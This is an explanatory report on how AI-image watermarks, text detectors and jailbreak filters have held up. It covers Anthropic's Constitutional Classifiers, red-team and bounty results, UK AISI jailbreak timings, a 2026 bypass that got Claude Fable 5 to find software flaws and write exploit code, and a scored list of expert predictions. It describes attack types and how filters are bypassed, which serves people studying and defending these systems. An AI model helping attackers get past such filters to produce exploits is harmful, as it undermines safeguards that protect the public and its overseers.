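A rough calculation shows that a missing watermark is weaker evidence that a picture is real when people who make AI pictures avoid tools that add marks. Suppose a newsroom receives 100 real and 100 AI-made pictures, and its detector finds marks in 60 of the AI-made ones and none of the real ones. An unmarked picture then has a 29% chance of being AI-made, down from 50% before the check, so the result is useful. But if the AI-made pictures come from people who avoid marked tools, the detector might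 find only five, and an unmarked picture would still have a 49% chance of being AI-made, even though the detector would show the same message as before.

Wider coverage could make the problem worse even as the detector catches more fakes overall. If it found marks in 90 of the 100 AI-made pictures, unmarked pictures would usually be real, and the newsroom would learn to trust them. The ten fakes that got through would come disproportionately from determined forgers, who would benefit from that trust.

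This is more a reason to change how detectors report a missing mark than to abandon watermarks. Finding careless fakes quickly leaves fact-checkers more time for the difficult ones, and this benefit does not depend on anyone treating unmarked content as real. Ziv's argument would be stronger if studies showed that people make this mistake even when the tool warns them against it. The code requires developers to assess whether people understand detection results, but it sets no numerical standard and makes user-panel studies optional.

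## How jailbreak filters have been broken and repaired

A company that finds a weakness in its jailbreak filter can retrain the filter and protect every later conversation, but it cannot strengthen the watermark in an image people have already downloaded. Expert testers still get past even strong filters. Getting past the best filters now takes them hours instead of minutes, and companies have repaired several of the weaknesses that testers reported.

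### How a filter works and why companies can patch it

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get round this training. A filter is a second safeguard, made of classifiers separate from the chatbot's model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the filter that Anthropic built for Claude. An input classifier reads each request before the model answers. As the model writes its answer, an output classifier estimates after every word or word fragment how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. It can't take back what the user has already read, so the classifier has to recognise a harmful answer early.

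The two classifiers work better together than the input classifier does alone. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude a sample of the prompts that testers had written to beat the filter. With only its safety training, Claude gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

The word "constitutional" refers to a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to write many example exchanges, and the developers train the classifiers on them. When the developers learn of a new danger, they can extend the list and generate new training data without waiting for real cases.

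Patching works because the model and the filter both run on computers the company controls. Someone attacking a chatbot has to send each attempt through the live filter, where the company can ban the account, record the attempt and learn from it, so a jailbreak that works one week may fail the next. By contrast, someone trying to remove a watermark from an image can work on a private copy for as long as they like.

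A patch cannot take back dangerous instructions that someone has already obtained, and a company cannot patch a jailbreak it doesn't know about. Patching also fails for open-weight models, which people download and run themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that users of these models can switch off any accompanying classifiers and cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse.

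### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's two best-known results from 2025 came from different versions of its filter. The first came from a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant one method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of the 183 active participants found one in two months. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why Anthropic usually gives the figure as "over 3,000".

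None of the 113 reports participants submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it was far too strict to use. The test showed that a filter could resist skilled people for a long time if false alarms didn't matter.

The second version was meant to be practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded without the filter and 4.4% succeeded with it. The filter increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. It also increased computation by 23.7%.

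The 4.4% figure is little help in estimating how long the filter would withstand an adaptive attacker, because the test prompts did not change in response to the filter's verdicts. Anthropic learned more by opening a filtered version of Claude to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and challenging people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days.

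The Decoder (2025) quoted Anthropic researcher Jan Leike as saying, after the first success, that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. In its review, published on 13 February, Anthropic concluded that one of the four had found one and another had come close.

The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker without expertise would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, so the demo measured how long a filter lasts without maintenance. The demo was harder in that participants had only a week, while a real attacker has longer.

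Testing also exposed faults outside the classifiers. One participant in the earlier prototype test seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a software error. The error let some text through after the output classifier had flagged it, so retraining the classifier would not have fixed the problem.

### The second generation

The first filter judged requests and answers separately, and further testing found two kinds of attack that exploited this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate input classifier with an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This made the filter harder to beat but increased the computation it needed by half.

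Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that reduces the computation needed for filtering by checking traffic in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal calculations and so needs almost no extra computation. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. The probe can tolerate many false alarms because it only refers exchanges and does not refuse them. In a month of trials on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, or roughly one in every 110 that the probe had passed on. The paper reports that the system adds about 1% in computation.

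Cunningham and colleagues had red teams attack four versions of the filter. The researchers rated a vulnerability as high-risk if a single attack method got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Attack attempts | High-risk finds | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first generation = 100) |
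|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost saving is clear, but the other improvements are less certain. In the new tests, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% of traffic with the first-generation filter to 0.05% with the final one. Anthropic's announcement reports an 87% drop because it compares the final rate with the 0.38% from 2025.

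The evidence that the final version is harder to beat is that attackers made only one find in 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours. At the first generation's rate, that many attempts would have produced about 3.7 finds on average. If attempts were independent, the chance of one find or none at that rate would still be about 12%. The new filter is probably stronger, but this test alone doesn't establish it.

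Nobody in the test found a universal jailbreak for the final version. Participants in the reward programme had also failed to find a way to get nearly full detail on every question from the two-stage version without the probe. But expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and considerable effort. Whether participants in a reward programme find a universal jailbreak therefore depends on who they are and what tools they have.

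A successful jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap worried them because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### The UK AI Security Institute's record

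Companies' own tests are hard to compare because each company chooses the questions, the testers and the definition of success. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models from several leading developers and measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 trends report states that the experts had found one for every system they had tested.

The time they needed varied widely. The table combines results from the report with figures from a talk by Xander Davies of the Institute's red team (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*).

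| Comparison | Less resistant | More resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful topics against biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

The widely repeated claim that safeguards became 40 times harder to break comes from the first row. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described this as an improvement "between model generations". The figure compares two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects. A publicly known attack broke the earlier system, while the experts had to develop a new attack to break the later one. This is real progress, but two systems are too few to establish a trend.

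On one model, the difference between topics is about 30-fold, nearly as large as the improvement over six months. A company may protect its model well against requests about biological weapons and leave other subjects to the model's basic training. A forecast that a filter will hold for a year therefore needs to name both the company and the topic.

More capable models are not necessarily better protected. In a public competition the Institute ran with the testing company Gray Swan, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Davies attributes the gains mainly to companies' deliberate investment in defences. If that is right, progress in AI alone won't keep a filter working, and a company's protection could decline if it cuts its safety budget, even as its models improve.

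Attackers also improve. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks for filters from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had added specific defences, but according to the paper, better classifiers alone might not stop the attack.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, one of the world's most capable models, went offline in June 2026 because of a dispute over its jailbreak filter. Anthropic had released it to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable's filter sends flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic made the filter unusually strict, accepting that it would block many harmless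 requests.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past the filter and got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon told the administration on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

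Accounts of what followed differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

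The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's statement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced (Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). The order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison's script, which queried Fable about once a minute, stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m.

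### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic argued that the bypass exposed nothing dangerous. Fortune reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials the bypass was narrow and not a full jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

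Some outside specialists agreed. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and concluded that the researchers had obtained the kind of help that people defending software need every day (Kahn 2026, *Fortune*). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls.

The administration disagreed. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. On that view, a way past the filter matters because of what the model can do, even if the first person to get past it finds only minor flaws. A source familiar with the government's thinking also accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness", saying the company had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access.

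The published evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the bypass exposed, but it is less clear whether the filter worked as intended. After Fable's return, Anthropic published a list of the uses that the filter should and should not block. The list puts finding flaws that other models can also find in a low-risk category, where the filter lets many requests through. It puts exploit development in a high-risk category that Anthropic expects to block, and the one exploit demonstration seems to belong there. The filter therefore apparently missed something it was meant to block, although the miss gave an attacker nothing new.

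Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale that would settle such disputes largely in favour of its own reading. The scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can discover it. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools counts as informational, whatever its other ratings. Amazon's finding would presumably fall into that category if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct.

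The scale compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so the same jailbreak becomes less serious as other models gain the same abilities. In Anthropic's example, a model that helped someone find the software flaw Log4Shell would have done something serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find it, but the same help would count for nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw. A forecaster who counts every miss and one who counts only misses that help attackers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same filter.

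### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The government cleared Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, less than three weeks after going offline.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique and is weak evidence of how the filter would handle a new one. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. If they were right, the repair closed a small gap in a filter that was already good and may have added little protection overall.

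The new classifier blocked the specific technique, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. This partly bore out Moussouris, who had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass and that any attempt would make the model less useful to defenders. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users complaining about restricted coding tasks and blocked questions on basic biology.

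Companies can also reduce false alarms. On 7 August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology requests passed to the older model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The drop is an improvement only if the filter still catches harmful requests, since raising the threshold or blocking fewer topics would also produce it.

### Where filters stand in late 2026

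The strongest filters now withstand a wide range of jailbreaks, but some leading models remain easy to break. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models on requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every jailbreak attempt in the test, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between models.

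Fable's clean record covers only the attacks that FAR.AI ran. Before the model's release, participants in an outside reward programme had also failed to find a universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks that making any model completely resistant is probably impossible. It aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can find and fix the serious ones first. Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve.

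A filter can also lose its value without anyone breaking it. The Institute's trends report points out that the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so dangerous abilities eventually reach models that have no effective safeguards. It cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. If dangerous abilities spread at the same pace, even a perfect filter on a leading model would delay attackers' access to a new one by less than a year.

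## What was predicted and what happened

Since 2019, researchers, executives and forecasters have made many public predictions about whether detectors, watermarks and jailbreak filters would last. In a sample of 18, seven were right or have been right so far, but none of the seven gave a date. Two experts predicted that something would happen by a date that has since passed, one that deepfakes would become undetectable and the other that developers would solve jailbreaks, and both were wrong.

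### Eighteen predictions from 2019 to 2026

The sample, which is not random, consists of well-known statements by people who build or study these safeguards, some lesser-known opposing views, and two numerical forecasts. The lesser-known views include a 2023 FAR.AI essay, *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, and a reader's reply to a 2023 blog post by Schneier. One of the numerical forecasts comes from *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, a market on Manifold, where people bet play money. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the question.

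Eleven of the 18 predictions in the table are that detection or defence will fail or stay difficult, and seven are more hopeful. Famous predictions are probably bolder than most. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of AI forecasts, notes a similar bias in that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive progress. The share of correct predictions in the table is therefore a poor guide to how well experts predict in general.

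The verdicts are based on evidence up to early December 2026. A prediction is "too vague" if its wording fits opposite outcomes. It is "still open" if its deadline has not passed or, when it has no deadline, if later evidence could settle it either way.

| Who and when | Claim | Horizon and conditions | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Detection will get harder as language models get larger | No date | Up-to-date detectors caught a median of over 99% of rewrites by models released up to August 2026 | Wrong so far |
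| Hao Li, deepfake researcher, September 2019 | Undetectable deepfakes are coming | 6 to 12 months | The best model in a 2020 contest was 65% accurate on unseen videos | Wrong |
| Wang and colleagues, 2019 | AI-made images are easy to spot "for now" | No date | By 2023 their detector caught only 3–5% of images from diffusion models | Right |
| Forecasters on the Hypermind platform, 2021 | The best image classifier will score 70.4% on a test of resistance to attack | 30 June 2022 | 66.6% | Scored: 3.8 points too high |
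| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist then at OpenAI, November 2022 | A watermark is detectable in a few hundred words or word fragments, but an AI paraphrase defeats it | No date | Paraphrasing cut SynthID-Text's TPR from 99.9% to 35.1% | Right |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, January 2023 | No detector will be perfect, and determined people will get round it | No date; users who try to evade | Automated disguise cut Pangram's TPR from 96% to 27% | Right |
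| Sadasivan and colleagues, 2023 | Even the best detector will get worse as models improve | No date; models must write more like people | Gemini 4 Carbon had a TPR of 97% at an FPR of 0.01% in 2026 | Still open |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023 | Detection stays possible | No date; enough text, and some difference from human writing | Detectors still classify whole documents well | Right |
| FAR.AI, 2023 | Researchers are unlikely to make AI systems robust to attack within a decade | About 2033; addressed to people who expect transformative AI soon | UK government experts had broken every system they tested by December 2025 | Still open |
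| OpenAI, 2023 | AI detectors do not work, and small edits evade them | A verdict on 2023 | In a 2025 audit, Pangram missed under 3% of AI texts and flagged no human ones | Right then, out of date by 2025 |
| Schneier, September 2023 | Detectors will not win the arms race | No date | Depends on the use and the attacker | Too vague |
| Brad Templeton, replying to Schneier, September 2023 | Later detectors will catch text that escapes today's | "Years" | On the same documents, accuracy rose from 55% with a 2024 model to 94% with a 2026 one | Right |
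| Soheil Feizi, computer scientist, October 2023 | No reliable watermark exists | A verdict on 2023 | SynthID survives screenshots but not advanced removal methods | Too vague |
| David Dalrymple ("Davidad"), research funder, June 2024 | Jailbreaks will be a solved problem | End of 2024 | Experts were still breaking every system a year later | Wrong |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI's future, April 2025 | A leading model will be extremely robust to jailbreaks | July 2027; only on the company's own servers | Some models resist most attacks | Still open |
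| Jabarian and Imas, September 2025 | Detectors' high accuracy may not last | No date | Pangram caught 34% of GPT-5.4's abstracts in March 2026 | Right |
| Manifold traders, undated | 22% chance that an open-weight model will reliably withstand jailbreaks | 1 January 2026 | None did | Scored: error of 0.05, where 0 is perfect |
| Goedecke, July 2026 | Text watermarks will "always" be trivial to remove | Forever | True of current watermarks | Still open |

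### Text, images and video

OpenAI based its 2019 prediction on tests showing that text from larger GPT-2 models was harder for detectors to classify. Its best detector was about 95% accurate on the largest GPT-2. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors were more accurate than that on far larger models, although they classified only scientific abstracts. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained only to imitate text, whereas developers also train today's chatbots to please users.

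Hao Li's deadline was too early, but his prediction looks better today than it did in 2020. The conventional detectors that Liang and colleagues tested in 2026 did little better than guessing on videos from recent generators. Newer detectors do much better on generators included in their training, so even now the fakes are undetectable only to some detectors. Viewers of Li's CNBC interview could also have taken "undetectable" to mean that people would be unable to spot the fakes, even if software could.

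In 2023, OpenAI guidance that Schneier quoted answered the question of whether AI detectors work with "In short, no", but added that they could not identify AI text "yet". One of Schneier's readers objected that OpenAI had a commercial interest in saying no. That is a reason for suspicion, but the answer was fair for the tool OpenAI knew best, its own classifier, which had caught only 26% of AI text. OpenAI also reported that a detector it had tried to train labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-written. The answer was out of date after 2025, because other detectors had surpassed OpenAI's.

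Schneier's forecast, "I don't think the detectors are going to win this arms race", does not define winning, and a detector that fails at one task could still be good enough for another. A university that wants to punish a student needs near certainty about one essay. Another reader, Benjamin Shropshire, described a case with much lower requirements. If someone spent $100,000 on ten million AI-written posts, an investigator who caught fewer than 1% of them could still learn which topics the campaign was promoting.

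Templeton replied that detectors "get to improve after the fact". A student who submits an AI-written essay has to evade later detectors as well as today's, because a university can withdraw a degree long after awarding it. Desai and colleagues found that newer general-purpose models classified the same documents far more accurately than older ones, which supports the claim that detection improves. Specialised detectors do not improve automatically, however. Nakajima and Mizuno found that a detector trained only on text from new models could miss almost all text from old ones. Better detection of old essays also does not establish that students worry about later detection when they decide whether to cheat.

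### Watermarks

Before any major chatbot had a text watermark, Aaronson correctly predicted both the strength and the main weakness of the technique. His forecast could not settle whether companies would use it. Google put a text watermark into Gemini in 2024. OpenAI, for which Aaronson had designed his watermark, did not announce an extension of its labelling work to text until October 2026, and then only for the European Union.

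Feizi, who co-wrote Sadasivan and colleagues' paper, gave his verdict on watermarks after his team had broken the ones it tested. Whether that verdict still holds depends on what the watermark is used for. Fact-checkers can rely on SynthID's image watermark quite often to expose careless hoaxers, as they could with the fake picture of Mitch McConnell, but a court can't rely on it to determine whether a skilled forger made a picture.

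Goedecke's main claim has held for the five months since he made it, but two of his expectations about how companies would comply with European law have not come true so far. He expected a free public tool for checking text watermarks. Anthropic instead limits its detector to approved users, which the EU's code of practice allows for now. He also thought the law's requirement for interoperable marks would lead companies to publish their methods and perhaps agree on a common one, but each company's text watermark still requires that company's own detector.

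He was also fairly sure that OpenAI and Anthropic were sometimes marking text with unusual characters that look like ordinary ones, such as a space of a slightly different width. The watermark Anthropic announced a month later works through word choice, like Google's. That announcement does not disprove his suspicion about earlier text, and he cites one case in which Anthropic's coding tool used such characters to tag suspicious requests. But preparing to remove unusual characters would not have helped anyone remove the announced watermark.

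### Jailbreaks

Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, made his prediction after Zou and colleagues published a way to train a model to interrupt its own harmful answers. By "solved" he meant roughly that a company could offer a model with dangerous abilities online and be reasonably certain that users would not draw them out. Pressman (2024) turned the prediction into a Manifold market, *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle*. The market would resolve to "yes" if three respected experts publicly stated before the end of the year that the problem was solved in principle. Traders put the chance at 4%.

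In September, some evidence seemed to support Dalrymple's optimism. A commenter on the market reported that none of the roughly 500 entrants in a public contest had broken three models that used the new method and related methods. Another replied that these models also refused a harmless request to explain how to grow roses. Pressman agreed that such a model would not count, because a company had to be willing to deploy the solution. Anthropic's prototype filter was also too strict to use.

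One trader, Charles Foster, asked whether a company could meet the definition by banning anyone who tried to jailbreak its model. Pressman answered that people in AI safety usually reject such solutions because they fear that even one successful jailbreak could be disastrous. The question matters more now because companies have come to rely on bans, monitoring and quick patches. Jailbreaks look closer to solved if these measures count than if the model has to resist every attack by itself.

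Other forecasters use different standards. FAR.AI's essay counts robustness as solved once nobody can, in practice, exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller failures remain. Carlini's standard is an open-weight model that has been public for a while without any research paper showing how to break it. Carlini compares this to how Linux or Chrome resists attack. A model on a company's servers could meet FAR.AI's standard even if every open-weight model failed Carlini's.

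Downloadable models are still far from Carlini's standard. In a 2026 test of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attackers with little skill got past its safeguards at least 98% of the time in every area tested, and a public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked unchanged. Even for hosted models, the question Dalrymple expected to be settled in 2024 was still open in June 2026, when Willison wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with a class of attacks researchers described in 2023.

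*AI 2027* describes a fictional company that releases a cheap, capable model in July 2027. The model could help terrorists if they stole it, but it resists jailbreaks so well that they can get little out of it while it stays on the company's servers. This level of resistance could arrive on time. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attempt in FAR.AI's test a year before that date, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable. People may still disagree in August 2027 about whether the scenario was right, because it calls the model "extremely robust" without specifying how many hours or dollars a jailbreak would take.

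### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, ran a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best results that AI would achieve on four tests by 30 June 2022. Three tests measured ability, and the fourth measured how well image classifiers withstand attack. The fourth test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. An attacker changes the pixels of each photograph slightly to mislead a classifier, and the score is the share of photographs that the classifier still gets right.

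| Test | Forecast | Result | Within the forecasters' 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

Ability improved faster than the forecasters expected on all three tests, while robustness was the only area that improved less than they expected. The robustness error was fairly small, and the result fell near the edge of their stated range but still inside it. The incentives were also weak, because each test's $5,000 prize fund was spread over four years and 60 to 70 participants, or about $20 per person for each year's question.

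Results from later years add no evidence on robustness. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), a review of the second year, scored only MATH and MMLU. AI reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both well within the forecasts that Steinhardt and the forecasting site Metaculus had made a year earlier. Hypermind's forecasters were again far off on MMLU.

FAR.AI's essay offers some reasons why robustness lags. A leading defence in 2022 could guarantee only 54.6% accuracy on ImageNet, a large photo collection, against changes too small for a person to see, while ordinary classifiers had reached 62% on unaltered photographs ten years earlier. More capable systems are not automatically more robust. The essay describes a program that beat KataGo, a Go-playing system stronger than any human, in 97% of games after training with less than 14% of the computing power used for KataGo. In a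 talk quoted by Willison (2024), Carlini drew a similar lesson for chatbots from image classifiers, where researchers had written thousands of papers on how to mislead the classifiers and found very few effective defences.

CIFAR-10 is a poor substitute for a test of jailbreak filters. Nobody patches the classifier or bans the attacker during the test, and the classifier has to answer every time, whereas a chatbot can refuse. A commenter on Pressman's market thought language models were turning out to be much easier to protect than image classifiers. When UK experts compared two systems, the later one did take hours to break, compared with minutes for the earlier one. Someone extrapolating from CIFAR-10 would have correctly predicted that attackers would keep winning, but would probably have underestimated how much harder the attacks would become.

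### Other tournaments and markets

Forecasting platforms have resolved very few questions about detectors or jailbreaks. By contrast, Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed 69 resolved Metaculus questions from a set of 111 about AI progress. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for 2025 about AI's test scores, its risks, company revenues and public concern, but not about whether safeguards would hold. The closest question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make a biological or similar weapon. The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. Forecasters had therefore underestimated how soon companies would need strong filters.

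The Forecasting Research Institute runs large tournaments on catastrophic risks and has questions that stay open until 2030. The ones highlighted in its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* concern public health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons.

Manifold has markets on jailbreaks, but they are small. A user called Interrobang asked whether anyone would jailbreak GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, before 6 September 2025, about a month after its release. The market had 15 traders and closed at a 99% probability of yes. The question was easy because one successful jailbreak was enough for a yes, and people can run and alter the model at home.

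The market on Carlini's question has just seven traders and 116 units of play money. Its prices imply a 22% chance of a robust open-weight model by the start of 2026, 51% by the start of 2027 and 83% by the start of 2030. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. No such model had appeared by the start of 2026, so the first forecast scores 0.22² ≈ 0.05, much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. If none appears in the next four weeks, the second will score 0.26, slightly worse than that baseline.

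Carlini also asked his readers 30 questions about AI and had them give ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) found the ranges far too narrow. On a question about programming contests, they overlapped so little that at most half of the respondents could be right. Readers were pessimistic on what was evidently the jailbreak question, where one person's entire explanation was "pliny", the name of a well-known jailbreaker. They may prove right, but their narrow ranges on other questions are a reason to discount their confidence.

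Experts seem to forecast better when asked for numbers. After the first year of the contest, Steinhardt thought, based on informal conversations, that AI researchers were worse than general forecasters at predicting AI progress. In the second year, he compared formal forecasts from a tournament and judged that the AI experts had done better than the "superforecasters", people with strong records on other subjects. The superforecasters had at first been 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be under 55%, because they had missed a new model that had just raised the record from 7% to 50%. Detectors can get worse just as suddenly, as they did when GPT-5 appeared, so a forecaster who follows a smooth trend can be badly wrong within a day.

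### Why the predictions went wrong

People may have made these errors because they treated detectors as fixed while generators improved. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, a text detector trained once on GPT-4 missed almost every rewrite by GPT-5 and later OpenAI models, while detectors retrained for each release caught a median of over 99%. The prediction that detectors will fail is therefore true only of those that are not maintained. But that assumption does not explain OpenAI's mistake in 2019, because OpenAI had trained detectors on the larger models too. Dalrymple seems to have made the reverse mistake, by underestimating how quickly attackers would adapt. Within months, commenters on Pressman's market were discussing automated attacks spread over several messages, which the early successes against single-message attacks did not cover.

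Many of the disagreements, though fewer of the errors, came from confusing unedited content with disguised content. Altman and Templeton were both right, but Altman was talking about people determined to evade detection, and Templeton about AI text that a student hands in and cannot change later. OpenAI's 2023 answer combined the two cases, and only the part about evasion still holds. Pangram did well on ordinary AI abstracts and badly on disguised ones, so pessimists and optimists could both cite it in the same month.

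A prediction without a date is very hard to get wrong. Wang and colleagues' "for now" would have counted as right whether their detector had failed in 2021 or in 2035. The seven successful predictions in the table therefore look more impressive than they are, because none of them gave a date. They would have been little help to a publisher deciding whether to buy a two-year licence for a detector.

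Some predictions about technology also depended on what companies would choose to do. Aaronson's watermark worked in 2022, but OpenAI did not put it into ChatGPT. Pressman expected a similar delay in adopting a solution to jailbreaks, because users dislike chatbots that refuse too much, so his market covered only whether the problem was solved "in principle". A forecast about how well users are protected would also have to cover adoption.

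### Turning a vague prediction into a question

Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, observes that confident people tend to make claims that nobody can refute. "AIs can never reason" is safe from any evidence, while a claim that AI will never beat a person at Go is not. Goedecke's claim that text watermarks will always be trivial to remove lies somewhere in between. A single robust watermark would refute it, but nothing could ever confirm it, and people could argue endlessly about what is trivial. A version that others could score might read:

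> In the largest independent test published in 2027, will the detector for a commercially used text watermark still detect at least 80% of watermarked passages after one automatic paraphrase, at a false positive rate of 1%? The test must use at least 1,000 watermarked passages of 300 to 400 words, at least 10,000 human passages, and a publicly downloadable paraphrasing model that adds no watermark. Human readers must find that at least 90% of the paraphrases keep the original meaning. If nobody publishes such a test, the question is void.

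The sample sizes keep chance from deciding the result. With 1,000 passages, a measured TPR of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points, and 10,000 human passages should produce about 100 false flags, enough to check the FPR. Without the condition about meaning, an attacker could "remove" a watermark by replacing the text with nonsense. Pressman's rule that a safe model must also be useful serves the same purpose. The last sentence matters because companies restrict access to their detectors, so if a lack of tests counted as a "no", Goedecke could win just because outsiders were unable to check.

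The question also leaves little to a judge's discretion, because a published measurement settles it and traders don't have to trust whoever resolves it. In Pressman's market, both he and Dalrymple were on the list of experts whose endorsement could count, and both held shares that would gain from a "yes". Traders seem to have trusted Pressman, who offered to sell his shares and promised a full public explanation if he ever relied on his own endorsement.

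A good question should also have an answer that would change somebody's mind. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such questions in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their estimates of the risk from AI, and produced 75 questions. Asking whether paraphrasing will weaken the SynthID-Text watermark would teach little, because tests have already found that it does. It would be more useful to ask whether any watermark will survive paraphrasing, since people who agree with Goedecke would answer differently from those who expect better designs.

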